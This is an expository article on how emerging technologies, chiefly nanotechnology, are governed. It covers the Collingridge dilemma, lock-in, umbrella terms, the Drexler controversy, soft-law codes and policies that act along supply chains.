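# Tentative and De Facto Governance of Emerging Science and Technology

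## Why are emerging technologies hard to govern?

De facto governance and tentative governance describe how societies steer new technologies. De facto governance is the set of arrangements, intended and unintended, that shape a technology in practice, with no single actor responsible for the whole. In tentative governance, public bodies, firms or others take provisional measures, leave room to probe and learn, and revise the measures accordingly. Both concepts come from innovation studies (research on how new products and techniques arise and spread) and from science and technology studies (research on science and technology as social activities). Scholars at the University of Twente in the Netherlands and the University of Sussex in England did much of the work. They were thinking of fields such as nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. In these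 fields, regulators know little at first about what a technology will do, and by the time they know more, the technology is hard to change.

Governance is broader than government, which consists of the ministries, parliaments, courts and agencies with legal powers to tax, spend, permit and forbid. Arie Rip, a Twente scholar of science and technology, defines governance as "all structuring of action and interaction that has some authority and/or ...". *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (Rafols, van Zwanenberg and colleagues, 2009) uses the same definition, which covers such structuring whether or not anyone meant to govern. Under this definition, an insurer that refuses to cover a material helps govern it, as do a standards committee that sets how laboratories measure it and a parliament that passes a law on chemicals.

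### What makes a technology "emerging"

People used the phrase "emerging technology" for decades without agreeing on what it meant. In *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) searched a large database and found 2,201 publications from 1971 to mid-2014 with the phrase or a close variant in the title. They narrowed these to twelve core studies that define the term, from which they drew five attributes of emerging technologies.

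Radical novelty means that the technology does something new, or does an old job on a different basic principle, as an electric car does compared with a petrol one. The novelty is relative to the field of use. Wireless transmission began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves, and it was radically novel again when used to communicate with lighthouses that telegraph wires could not reach, then in broadcasting, then in Wi-Fi. Relatively fast growth is measured against other technologies in the same field, by numbers of researchers, firms, papers, patents or products, or by funding. Coherence means that people from separate lines of research form a community, and that the technology becomes and remains distinct from the technologies it developed from. Prominent impact may affect the whole economy, as with computing, or only one part of it, as with a diagnostic test that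 changes how doctors handle a single disease. Uncertainty and ambiguity arise because most of the impact still lies in the future.

The twelve studies only partly agree on the five attributes. Nine mention impact and seven mention uncertainty, but only two mention novelty. Rotolo and colleagues also rejected a basis in science, a popular candidate, because engineers can often make a technology work without a scientific breakthrough. In the 1930s, for example, aircraft builders greatly improved the aerodynamics of their planes by replacing dome-headed rivets with flush ones, which required no major new science.

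The attributes also change over time, which probably matters more for governance than the list itself. Before emergence, novelty and uncertainty are high while impact, growth and coherence are low, and the technology may never emerge. During emergence, all of these change quickly as a community forms, some lines of development are abandoned, and papers and patents increase rapidly. Afterwards, growth levels off or declines, novelty fades, and people can perhaps assign probabilities to outcomes. Rotolo and colleagues draw these changes as S-shaped curves, three rising and two falling, which are a qualitative sketch and not a fit to data. If the sketch is roughly right, knowledge about a technology improves during the same period in which people and money gather around it.

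### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

In *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise*, Stirling distinguishes "risk" from "uncertainty", near-synonyms in everyday speech, by how well people can define the possible outcomes and whether they have any basis for giving those outcomes probabilities.

| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes poorly defined |
|---|---|---|
| **Some basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
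| **No basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Under risk, the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known, as they are for an insurer with decades of accident records. Standard risk assessment multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Under uncertainty, the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. For example, a toxicologist may understand lung inflammation and suspect that a new particle causes it, but have no data to estimate how often. Under ignorance, some of the possible outcomes are unknown, so no calculation can include them. Stirling argues that the techniques of risk assessment, by definition, do not apply under uncertainty or ignorance. An analyst who still produces a number has to make up either the probabilities or the list of outcomes.

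Ambiguity arises when people disagree about what would count as a harm or what the technology is for, and better data on frequencies will not settle that. Rotolo and colleagues trace it to social groups that hold diverging values and read different meanings into the same technology. They use the word somewhat more loosely than Stirling does, including some gaps in knowledge that would fall under ignorance in Stirling's table. They also treat uncertainty and ambiguity as matters of degree. A regulator can easily face several of these conditions at once: ordinary risk from a solvent in the factory, uncertainty about the new particle that the factory makes, and ignorance about what customers will eventually do with it.

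### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of timing in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people could still control it, but they cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

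The motor car, whose history Collingridge reviewed, illustrates the early shortage of knowledge. In May 1906, according to the UK parliamentary record, the member for Barnstaple in Devon asked a minister about a rural council's complaint that dust from motor vehicles was damaging crops and making the highways dangerous to ordinary traffic. The minister had passed the complaint to a Royal Commission on Motor Cars. The government therefore had an official inquiry and local complaints to inform it while cars were still few. But this complaint was about dust, and a commission in 1906 had little hope of foreseeing smog or suburbs that people could reach only by driving.

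Experience since 1980 shows that some new technologies can be controlled, which the dilemma, taken literally, would rule out. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article covering some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, recounts that regulators have done fairly well where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. New machines still burn fuel and emit known pollutants, which officials can measure and limit. Regulators often acted late (millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up), but they did catch up.

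The article also presents nuclear power as a safety success, although Collingridge thought it the strongest example of his dilemma. Engineers could build several layers of protection into each plant, and the small number of plants made supervision easier. This answers only part of his criticism, because he also objected to long lead times, large units and heavy capital costs, which make a wrong choice expensive to undo even if it injures nobody.

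According to the same article, control has gone badly when the mechanism of harm was newly identified, when the risks depended on how people and politics responded to an innovation, or when the capabilities were diffuse and weakly defined. Many emerging technologies fit at least one of these descriptions. It therefore seems best to treat the dilemma as a tendency that varies in strength from case to case and is likely to be strong for the technologies that scholars of emergence study.

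Collingridge put little faith in better forecasting and advised choosing decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. That means keeping several technical options alive, choosing many small units over a few very large ones, favouring low fixed costs when nobody can say in advance what a remedy would cost, and continuing to look for errors after the decision. This flexibility sacrifices some economies of scale. Genus and Stirling think that later writers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more than they engage with his remedies. They also find a gap in the remedies, because Collingridge never explains how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence when others hold more power.

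### How lock-in builds up

Lock-in is a state in which investments, habits and institutions make a technology's path hard to change. Collingridge called it entrenchment. It builds up through ordinary steps, each of which may be reasonable at the time. In the case of the car, manufacturers invested in assembly plants, oil companies invested in refineries, governments built roads, and traders built filling stations along them. Insurers, mechanics and licensing offices developed routines around the car, and households got used to driving and moved to places where they had to. Nobody decided on the whole system, but each step made the next one easier and any alternative less convenient, until a city that wanted to change course had to deal with all of them together.

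Politics also makes emerging technologies hard to govern. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and collective. A technology is therefore likely to have organised defenders before it has organised critics.

Forecasts can also contribute. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in electricity supply. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast demand generously and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct. Investing in efficiency or smaller local plants then seems riskier than it is. Competition can have a similar effect when rivals race to perfect one design and stop exploring others. Deference to experts can too. Genus and Stirling cite the leading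 authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings resulted in an erroneous limit for safe exposure.

A technology may become hard to control before its risks are understood. In 2009, Rafols and colleagues noted that even massive research on the toxicity of nanomaterials would take decades to yield some scientific understanding, much longer than firms needed to bring the materials to market. Companies had invested in large plants for particular materials, such as titanium dioxide particles and carbon nanotubes, and those plants might already be producing lock-in that made the technology harder to control.

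### Where the two ideas came from

The ideas of de facto and tentative governance arose within a few years of each other, in overlapping circles of people. Rip wrote about de facto governance in an unpublished 2009 text, which Rafols and colleagues used, and then in a 2010 book chapter, *De facto Governance of Nanotechnologies*, which drew attention to how much governance of nanotechnology was already happening without anyone in charge. In October 2010 the University of Twente held an international conference on tentative governance, which its organisers described as creating room for openness, probing and learning instead of trying to limit options. Rip co-wrote a short contribution to the proceedings, *Assessing nanotechnologies* (van Lente, Rip and Stegmaier, 2010). In *Mapping the De Facto Governance of Emerging Science and Technologies*, Rotolo, Rafols and colleagues (2013) combined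 the two ideas with a method, using maps of publications and patents to inform tentative measures about existing arrangements. Kuhlmann, Stegmaier and Konrad (2019) introduced a special section of the journal *Research Policy* with *Tentative Governance of Emerging Science and Technology*, in which they described tentative governance as "prudent and preliminary rather than assertive and persistent".

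The two ideas address different halves of Collingridge's problem. De facto governance is a descriptive idea and mostly concerns power. If investors, standards committees, insurers and users already steer a technology, anyone who wants to change its course has to know what they are doing and why, and a policy that ignores them will probably achieve little. Tentative governance mostly concerns knowledge. It is a way of acting before the facts are known, on the assumption that some beliefs will turn out to be wrong. The two overlap somewhat, because a measure that officials regard as provisional becomes another arrangement that others adapt to. A regulator may formally keep a rule open to revision and still find it hard to revise, because firms have built their plants to comply with it.

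## What is de facto governance, and how does it arise?

When Arie Rip wrote *De facto Governance of Nanotechnologies*, regulators in Europe and the United States were still reviewing their rules and considering voluntary reporting by firms as a transitional measure. But governance in his broad sense was already under way, "without any particular actor being responsible" for it. Researchers knew which projects funders favoured, and firms knew which risks worried insurers.

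Konrad and Böhle (2019), in *Socio-technical futures and the governance of innovation processes*, count the ways people come to define and approach problems as part of de facto governance. Deliberate attempts to govern by ministries, firms and campaigners all contribute to it, but it cannot be reduced to any one of them. Laws are among these contributions, so de facto governance is not the opposite of regulation.

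Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, conclude that governance is largely a matter of "what is happening anyway" and of how people modulate it with reference to public interests. On this view, a regulation intervenes in governance that already exists and depends on it for its effect. A duty to report nanomaterials, for example, will achieve little unless laboratories can measure them and firms agree on what counts as one.

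### Promises that turn into requirements

People who promote a new technology make promises about it to raise money and attract colleagues. Once others have planned around a promise, it starts to work as a requirement. Moore's Law began as an observation that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a steady rate. According to Rip's *Processes of entanglement*, it became a self-fulfilling prophecy from the late 1970s. It was also a key reference for the industry's technology roadmap, which a growing consortium regularly updated and which shaped individual firms' strategies. Nobody could order a firm to keep pace, but a company that made chip-making equipment ignored the roadmap at its own risk, because it could expect its customers to want the next generation on schedule and its rivals to supply it.

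Governments also govern through expectations. Konrad and Böhle describe a study by Hielscher and Kivimaa of smart electricity meters in Britain. Policymakers used expectations about the meters to justify introducing them, which is governance by expectations. They also worked to keep those expectations stable by linking the meters to new energy goals as the goals changed, which is governance of expectations. A promise can keep attracting support even after projects based on it fail. In the 1990s, government agencies and city governments invested in projects for an "information superhighway". Rip and Voß recount that when projects failed, the investors blamed particular circumstances and funded more projects.

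Promises about a new technology may constrain policymakers much more than companies. *Dual dynamics of promises, and waiting games around emerging nanotechnologies* describes how diffuse, open-ended promises carry weight in policy debates but leave companies with little idea of what customers will eventually want. Companies are then reluctant to invest, and the resulting "waiting game" can prevent the promise from coming true. None of the companies would have chosen this result, though each may be acting sensibly.

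### Umbrella terms

The word "nanotechnology" implied a set of promises. Rip and Voß call such a word an umbrella term, meaning a label that covers many separate lines of research and connects them, as a group, to something society wants. Funders can cite it to justify a budget, and researchers to apply for a share.

Norio Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974, but it had little effect for 25 years. When Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer won a Nobel Prize in 1986 for the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms, neither the press release nor their acceptance speech mentioned nanotechnology. A British national initiative that began the same year used the word but failed to interest industry. Many scientists whose work would later count as nanotechnology were happy to call it materials science or supramolecular chemistry.

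In 1997, Mihail Roco, an adviser at the US National Science Foundation, organised a meeting to bring together scattered work across government agencies. A working group of these agencies spent 1998 developing a common vision, and in early 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Rip and Voß call this a "clinching event", in which the supply of research and the demand for it met under a shared name. They add that people can recognise such an event only in retrospect. Other governments compared their spending with America's and argued that they must not fall behind. Research institutes put "nanotechnology" in their names. Publishers had launched 18 journals devoted to the field by 1998 and 165 by 2010.

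Once an umbrella term is established, avoiding it puts researchers at a disadvantage. A chemist who refused to use the word would have given up funding that competitors were using. The term later also constrained the researchers who used it, because politicians wanted something in return for the funding. In the Netherlands, the publicly funded consortium NanoNed (2003–2010) presented its work as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to frame much of its research around energy, water, health and food, and came under political pressure to spend 15% of its budget on questions related to risk.

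Not every label acquires this force. "Sustainability science", "earth system science" and "global change research" have competed to describe research on sustainable development, and no single event had settled which label would prevail when Rip and Voß wrote. One difficulty is that the benefits of such research are global, while most of the agencies that would fund it are national.

### How agendas narrow

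A shared label does not determine which questions people will pursue under it. *Tracing emerging irreversibilities in emerging technologies* describes how early patterns in expectations and agendas make a field less open and eventually constrain what researchers, firms and policymakers do. These agendas form without a committee setting them, as people in laboratories, newspapers, parliaments and trade associations discuss the technology. People in one of these places often take for granted what people in another have settled.

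Rip and Marloes van Amerom traced two such agendas in a chapter of *Governing Future Technologies* (Kaiser, Kurath and colleagues, 2010). They compare the outcome to a landscape whose slopes make some movements easier than others without dictating a route. Their evidence comes from publications, newsletters, blogs and their own experience moving among nanotechnologists. It is good for reconstructing a sequence of events but weaker for showing that one event caused the next.

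### The exclusion of Eric Drexler

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined "molecular assemblers", machines that would build products atom by atom. To make useful amounts of anything, the assemblers would also have to build copies of themselves. Drexler calculated that if an assembler took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, the number of assemblers would double 36 times in ten hours, from one to about 68.7 billion. In less than two days, they would outweigh the Earth, having consumed it and turned it into "grey goo".

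Scientists discussed this vision fairly constructively in the 1990s. The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley attended meetings of Drexler's Foresight Institute and acknowledged that they inspired him. The mood changed around 2000. The US initiative brought large sums into the field, and researchers with very different ideas of nanotechnology competed for them. Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, publicly called for limits on the new technologies. In 2001, Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to place single atoms precisely and too sticky to release them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such a device, and that living cells assemble molecules all the time.

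Chance played a part in April 2003, when *The Mail on Sunday* reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. Promoters of nanotechnology feared a public backlash, and several prominent people ridiculed the idea. The promoters may have misjudged the public, because when the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, searched the internet in 2004, it found that most references to the threat came from promoters and scientists worried about public misunderstanding.

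By the end of 2003, Drexler had been marginalized. A bill in the US House of Representatives had called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was feasible. Nanoscientists protested, industry representatives may have lobbied, and the final Act instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists already knew was a real process. In December, Smalley and Drexler set out their cases in *Chemical & Engineering News*. The exchange was somewhat inconclusive, but officials, business people and many scientists treated it as a victory for Smalley.

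The exclusion then became locked in. In 2004, Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, published an article arguing that manufacturing at this scale no longer needed self-replicating machines. The article was an attempt to rejoin the mainstream, but journalists reported it as an admission of defeat, which damaged his credibility further. Rip and van Amerom distinguish Drexler the person from "DREXLER", the figure that others argued against, and by this time the figure was overshadowing the person. The idea did not entirely disappear. In 2007, a British research council granted £2.5 million for work on a machine that could build materials molecule by molecule, using a different method from Drexler's.

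### How nanoparticle risk became respectable

Concern about nanoparticles moved from the fringe to the mainstream. In January 2002, Munich Re, which insures other insurers, published a report on the risks of nanotechnology, and hardly anyone responded. That summer, the ETC Group proposed that manufacturers stop making nanomaterials until people knew more about their environmental effects. Promoters denied there was a risk. In July 2003, Greenpeace UK published a milder report that did not call for a moratorium, and Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, called the report "industrial terrorism".

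The newspaper story about Prince Charles also contributed to the British government's decision in June 2003 to commission a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The two academies dismissed grey goo, but in July 2004 they advised caution about a much more plausible danger, the release of nanoparticles into the environment, because so little was known about the effects.

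Two months earlier, in May 2004, another reinsurer, Swiss Re, had published a report linking the risks of nanotubes to those of asbestos, which had been a financial disaster for the insurance industry. Rip and van Amerom say the balance then shifted irreversibly and discussing the risks of nanoparticles became fully legitimate. In October, the new International Council on Nanotechnology set out to assess and reduce those risks. Its founding sponsors included DuPont, L'Oréal and Unilever, and even the NanoBusiness Alliance had representatives on it. Congressman Sherwood Boehlert, who had responded to the Greenpeace report by remarking that there would always be people on the extreme, called for more spending on risk research in 2005.

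Rip and van Amerom argue that Swiss Re's report would not have had this effect two years earlier, citing the silence that greeted Munich Re's earlier report. The comparison is suggestive, but the two reports also differed in content. Munich Re raised concerns in general terms, while Swiss Re named a specific material and a very expensive precedent. Toxicologists had also presented new results between the two reports. Timing and content probably both contributed.

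Agreement that the main issue was the toxicity of particles also drew attention away from other questions. Around 2000, for example, participants in American workshops had raised the possibility of a new arms race and of a "nano-divide" between rich and poor countries. Greenpeace was among the groups that continued to criticise the narrow focus.

### Codes and reporting schemes

By 2006, most people in the field accepted that there might be risks, but regulators still did not know exactly what to regulate. Regulators and companies turned to voluntary measures. Britain's environment ministry, DEFRA, introduced a scheme that year under which firms could volunteer information about their nanomaterials. DuPont and the American charity Environmental Defense proposed a risk assessment framework that agencies around the world could adopt. In September 2007, the Royal Society and an industry association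 helped lead an initiative for a "Responsible Nanotechnologies Code", and the European Commission and individual firms offered their own codes.

Lawyers call such measures soft law, because no court enforces them. Rip argues that their force comes from the dependencies that build up around them. A firm that publishes a code has told its customers, insurers and critics what to expect, and they can complain if it falls short. Officials who later write a binding rule are likely to look at what careful firms already do, so each firm has some reason to join early and influence the voluntary version. Firms also share a reputation. In April 2006, a German bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano made users ill. The aerosol was the cause, and the product may not have contained any nanomaterial, but the industry first worried about the image of "nano". Some firms removed the word from their labels.

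The existence of a code seems to be weak evidence that it constrains anyone. Abbott, Marchant and Corley reviewed eleven soft-law mechanisms for nanotechnology and found that their record was mixed and that many contained only shallow commitments.

### Entanglement

Rip uses the word "entanglement" for a state in which actors depend on one another so much that they can no longer act independently. Even opponents can be entangled, as armies on a battlefield are, because each recognises the other as the enemy and acts accordingly. The firms and campaigners who met on the International Council on Nanotechnology were probably entangled in a milder way. The firms gained credibility from the campaigners' presence and the campaigners gained access, so either side would have lost something by leaving.

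Entanglement often spreads beyond the businesses that make and sell a product. Swiss Re made no nanomaterials and was concerned about its own financial exposure, but after its report, manufacturers had to answer questions they had been able to dismiss. Some people also create entanglements on purpose. Roco, whom Rip and Voß describe as an institutional entrepreneur, was well connected among scientists and in government, and he helped link the scientists' promises to the agencies' budgets.

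Formal authority has effects even when nobody uses it. Rip borrows the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for this. For example, a company may warn its suppliers to test their materials because regulation is coming. The company has then committed itself to the view that the materials need testing, and others can hold it to that view.

### From responsible development to safe innovation

The voluntary arrangements that Rip described have since multiplied. In the doctoral thesis *Too Enabling to Fail*, Surber (2025) studied the European case by interviewing experts, analysing stakeholders and mapping arguments. Europe's stated goal was generally "responsible development" but is increasingly "safe innovation". This seems to continue the narrowing that Rip and van Amerom saw in 2004, since "responsible" could at least include questions about the technology's purpose.

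Surber also reports the paradox that uncertainty has multiplied along with the tools of soft regulation, even though people designed codes and standards to cope with missing knowledge. One paper in the thesis is about professionals who anticipate bans on chemicals, and it treats these imagined laws as a way for people to coordinate. This is another example of governance by expectations, in this case expectations about regulation itself.

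The thesis takes its title from the argument that Europe has committed itself so heavily, politically and economically, to achieving safety through innovation that nanotechnology has become "too enabling to fail". In Rip's terms this is a lock-in, though of a promise rather than a particular material. Surber thinks people should negotiate the political tensions between safety and innovation openly, and is sceptical of efforts to fill a supposed "governance gap" with more toolkits. Because the thesis uses Ulrich Beck's theory of politics outside formal political institutions rather than Rip's theory, it is consistent with Rip's account but does not test it.

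### Is everything governance?

One objection to Rip's concept is that it covers too much, since almost everything structures action somehow. Mark Moore, in *On the Idea of Governance*, observes that people even describe kindness as "governed by human nature". A concept that applied equally to parliaments and human nature would not help anyone understand nanotechnology. *On the Very Idea of Governance* ties the word to control in action, and holds that conceiving of governance "merely as some process would not do". Delemarle and Laredo (2014), in *Governing radical change*, apply a stricter test than Rip does, recognising a governance arrangement once several arenas are robustly aligned. But the breadth is deliberate. *Reflexive co-evolution and governance patterns* (2017) explicitly attempts to include more patterns of governance than the literature usually does.

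The strongest reply is that Rip's definition also requires some authority or legitimacy. The melting point of gold and a shortage of helium both limit what a laboratory can do, but neither has any authority. People can cite a funder's criteria or a professional consensus about which ideas are serious as a reason why someone ought to behave differently, and they can dispute whether it should apply, which they can't do with a melting point. A stricter definition, under which governance began only when several arenas were aligned, would also exclude much of the campaign against Drexler, even though that campaign helped to settle which research the public would pay for.

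Anyone who claims to have found de facto governance should be able to say what the arrangement is, whom it constrains and where its authority comes from.

| Arrangement | Whom it constrains | Source of authority |
|---|---|---|
| "Nanotechnology" as a funding category | Researchers who need grants | Funders' control of budgets |
| The chip industry's roadmap | Firms that make chips or supply chip makers | A consortium that the industry recognises |
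| Treating molecular manufacturing as science fiction | Researchers who want money and standing | The prestige of leading scientists |
| Swiss Re's warning about nanotubes | Manufacturers and promoters | Expertise in risk, and the power to refuse cover |
| A waiting game | Firms that might invest | None, since nobody accepts a duty to wait |

The waiting game fails the test, even though it may restrain firms as effectively as a rule would. It is better described as an effect of governance, because the vague promises that produce it do have official backing. A code with only shallow commitments also fails, but because nobody can fill in the second column. Some cases will remain debatable because authority comes in degrees, but the test at least clarifies what is in dispute.

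### Unintended effects and unacknowledged power

The phrase "no actor responsible" can mean either that nobody intended an outcome or that somebody intended it but was never held accountable. Rip and van Amerom say they use the idea of entanglement partly to avoid "too-easy recourse" to explanations based on interests and power. This is sensible, since many of the events they describe surprised everyone involved. But talk of an "evolving landscape" can also make the effects of a lobbying campaign seem unintended.

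Both meanings fit parts of their story. Nobody planned for an article about grey goo to result in a report on nanoparticles, but the people who objected to a study of molecular manufacturing knew what they wanted. When a journalist asked Modzelewski whether the study ordered by Congress might still cover the subject, he replied, "knowing the parties influencing the study, I doubt it". Here, people who could in principle be identified were using their power. The focus on toxic particles is a mixed case. No single group designed it, but it suited promoters because companies can keep developing a material while researchers study its safety. A dispute about whether the material is worth having would threaten promoters much more.

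Konrad and Böhle point out that actors differ greatly in their ability to shape or question visions of the future. Describing an arrangement as having "no actor responsible" is therefore misleading if someone sought it in advance, or could change it now but prefers not to, even if chance also played a part. Investigators can often establish who wanted an outcome from drafts, minutes and lobbying records. It is harder to show that someone could have prevented it, because people who choose to do nothing rarely record that choice.

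## Can policy steer a technology that nobody controls?

In 2008 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an expert body that advised the British government, published a report on nanomaterials. The Commission recommended compulsory reporting of these materials, an early warning system and a partial revision of REACH, the European Union's law on chemicals. It also argued that governance should cover the direction of innovation as well as its risks, but gave only general advice on how to do this. In 2009 Rafols and colleagues used background research that a group at Sussex had done for the Commission to ask what such governance could achieve. They concluded that governments cannot decide what people will make from nanomaterials, but can influence the broad purposes the materials serve.

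### From a particle to a bathroom wall

Nanomaterials usually reach consumers inside other products. Firms buy them to improve a product, which other firms may then build into another. Rafols and colleagues trace titanium dioxide nanoparticles through one such chain. A university spin-off and a multinational chemical company jointly develop the particles. Manufacturers of ceramic tiles or glass buy them to make surfaces self-cleaning. Construction companies in several countries buy the tiles and windows, and estate agents sell the finished buildings to households. Eventually someone redecorating drills into the tiles or tears them out. That person probably does not know the particles are there, and the chemical company may not know which buildings contain them.

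Rafols and colleagues call innovation of this kind distributed, because people invent things at many points along the chain. With carbon nanotubes, for example, one firm may find a better catalyst for making them, another may mix them into plastic, and a third may print them with an inkjet printer. Each firm also commits to particular equipment, energy sources and customers, so lock-in can develop separately at every link.

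A single nanomaterial can also serve unrelated purposes. Saif Haque of Imperial College London studied how electric charge moves through nanostructured materials in order to make solar cells. What he learned about titanium dioxide led him to work on light-emitting displays and on chemical sensors that airports could use in security checks. Conversely, a solar cell can use carbon nanotubes, metal oxide crystals or quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals), so a government that restricts one of these may push manufacturers towards another.

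### Modulation instead of control

To steer a nanomaterial towards an outcome, a government would have to pick the right application in advance and then influence everyone whose decisions could affect whether it happens. These two problems make each other worse. If a material passes through five firms, and each could sell to three kinds of customer, there are 243 possible routes, before counting any new uses the firms invent.

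Better information would help only up to a point. In 2009 it was very poor. Manufacturers and their customers kept their dealings secret, the only public database of products relied on companies' websites, and consultants' estimates of the market differed by orders of magnitude. Rafols and colleagues wanted much more research on this, but argued that even complete information would leave too many independent decisions to coordinate. They pointed to chemicals, computing and biotechnology, which had similar properties and whose social outcomes proved highly unpredictable.

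Governments can still modulate the technology, which means nudging its development towards a broad goal without controlling the specific result. For example, a ministry can make clean electricity more profitable and let firms work out which materials help to produce it, though it cannot ensure that a promising particle ends up in solar cells rather than self-cleaning windows. The approach relies on Rip's point that policy intervenes in de facto governance that already exists. Some of this governance is ordinary law. *Regulatory Governance Approaches for Emerging Technologies* (Dorbeck-Jung and Bowman, 2017) notes that workplace safety rules, industry standards and liability law apply to a technology even before it reaches the market. A government therefore usually has some existing governance to adjust.

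### Early is not the same as upstream

In the 2000s, British scholars who wanted the public to have a say in nanotechnology called for "upstream" engagement, meaning early, while the direction of research was still open. But in industrial supply chain analysis, "upstream" had long meant far from the consumer. The two meanings coincide only if technologies move in a straight line from laboratory to factory to shop, and historical research has widely discredited that model.

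An architect who specifies self-cleaning glass for the first time is working downstream but at an early stage, because the building trade has not yet formed habits around the material. Improving a catalyst that factories have used for decades is upstream work at a late stage. Rafols and colleagues therefore want governments to act early at every point in the chain. A citizens' panel on research priorities may be worthwhile, but it will have little influence on the materials builders are choosing at the same time.

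Governments have also tended to promote technologies upstream and restrict them downstream, treating these as separate tasks. Rafols and colleagues argue that promoting one path holds back others, and that restricting a product indirectly promotes its substitutes. The first claim is harder to apply when a technology has many uses. If subsidies for solar cells lead to larger plants and cheaper titanium dioxide particles, everyone else who uses the particles benefits too. The subsidies are therefore probably better at holding back rival ways of generating electricity than at holding back unwelcome uses of titanium dioxide.

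### Measures for solar power

Rafols and colleagues reviewed British policies for promoting nanomaterials and found research grants, shared facilities and support for collaboration between universities and industry. They found no policies that acted downstream or tried to influence the direction of development. To show what was missing, they listed measures that could encourage the use of nanomaterials in solar cells.

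| Measure | Where it mainly acts | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring equipment and toxicology studies | Upstream and midstream | Nanomaterials |
| Research funding for public and private laboratories | Upstream | Renewable energy |
| Grants for production capacity | Midstream | Photovoltaics |
| Clearing-houses, which help manufacturers and possible users exchange knowledge | Midstream | Nanomaterials or renewable energy |
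| Public procurement, for example for street lighting | Downstream | Renewable energy |
| Rules requiring renewable energy in some new housing | Downstream | Housing |
| Tax incentives for households | Downstream | Household investment in photovoltaics |

They also suggest foresight or technology assessment exercises, which could inform any of these measures. Procurement may be especially useful against the waiting games described earlier, since it would give hesitant firms at least one definite customer.

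The measures closer to the consumer have less to do with any particular material. A research grant can specify titanium dioxide, but a building rule would only require a new house to use some renewable energy. A builder could comply with conventional silicon panels that contain no nanomaterial. That would still serve the goal as Rafols and colleagues present it, which is clean electricity. But the rule might hardly affect nanomaterials, and a government worried about a specific particle would still need a measure aimed at it.

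### How far the argument holds

The argument rests on a scoping study for the Royal Commission. Its examples show that a supply chain can branch in this way, but not how often it does. Rafols and colleagues did not compare places with and without downstream policies, so their claim that such policies can modulate nanomaterials is plausible but untested. *Missing links in nanomaterials governance* (Rafols, Van Zwanenberg and colleagues, 2011), the later journal version, keeps the argument but ties its criticism of upstream policy more closely to Britain.

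Rafols and colleagues accept that some technologies are easier to direct. Fuel cells, membranes for sanitation and chips for analysing cells have fairly clear functions, and a government can identify most of the companies involved. They also warn that their analysis may not apply to other kinds of nanotechnology.

A government may also be able to halt a technology whose uses nobody can direct, if it is willing to lose the good uses along with the bad. A long supply chain may have only a few producers at the top, and a regulator could restrict what they make without knowing where all of it would go. Many countries eventually banned asbestos, which industry had put into a huge range of products. The bans came too late for the buildings that already contained it, but they were effective against new supply.

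Modulation can also create lock-in. The Royal Commission had advised caution about technologies with features like those that worried Collingridge, such as long lead times and high capital costs. Smith and van Zwanenberg, two of the Sussex group, asked whether any successful technology avoids these features, since investment and habit help it succeed. A government that builds up a solar industry through procurement and grants will later find that industry expensive to redirect.

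### Five arenas

Markets also depend on shared rules. Before a tile manufacturer can buy particles with confidence, it has to agree with the seller on what they are and how to measure them. Delemarle and Larédo call the settings where people negotiate such rules "arenas", and they followed five of them in nanotechnology up to 2013. They judged an arena successful if it attracted new participants and people elsewhere used what it produced.

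A technical committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was the most successful body by this standard. Forty delegates attended its first meeting in 2005, and later meetings drew between 120 and 200. By June 2012 the committee had published 23 standardisation documents. Other bodies, including the technical association of the paper industry, left defining terms to it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) did the same in 2008. Its working party had planned to test 13 nanomaterials and then extend the method to others, but the work was too slow and expensive to repeat. Of the 37 documents it had produced by July 2013, 25 mostly reviewed or summarised what others were doing. Delemarle and Larédo call this a failure, but that judgement may have been premature. The OECD's *Rapport sur la mise en œuvre de la Recommandation de l’OCDE* (2025)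 covers how a formal recommendation on safety testing of nanomaterials has been applied, so the organisation had not given up on the subject.

Two other arenas had little influence. The International Council on Nanotechnology, which had brought firms and campaigners together in 2004, built a database of research on risks, but almost nobody involved in standardisation had heard of it. The European Commission wrote a voluntary code of conduct for research. Delemarle and Larédo checked the websites of 37 companies active in European nanotechnology and found that 15 mentioned specific guidelines, but none said it applied the Commission's code.

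Delemarle and Larédo suggest that arenas do better when they have a broad remit, clear procedures and an established organisation behind them. They studied only five cases, so this is still a hypothesis. They also measure success by whether people use a standard, not by whether it makes anyone safer.

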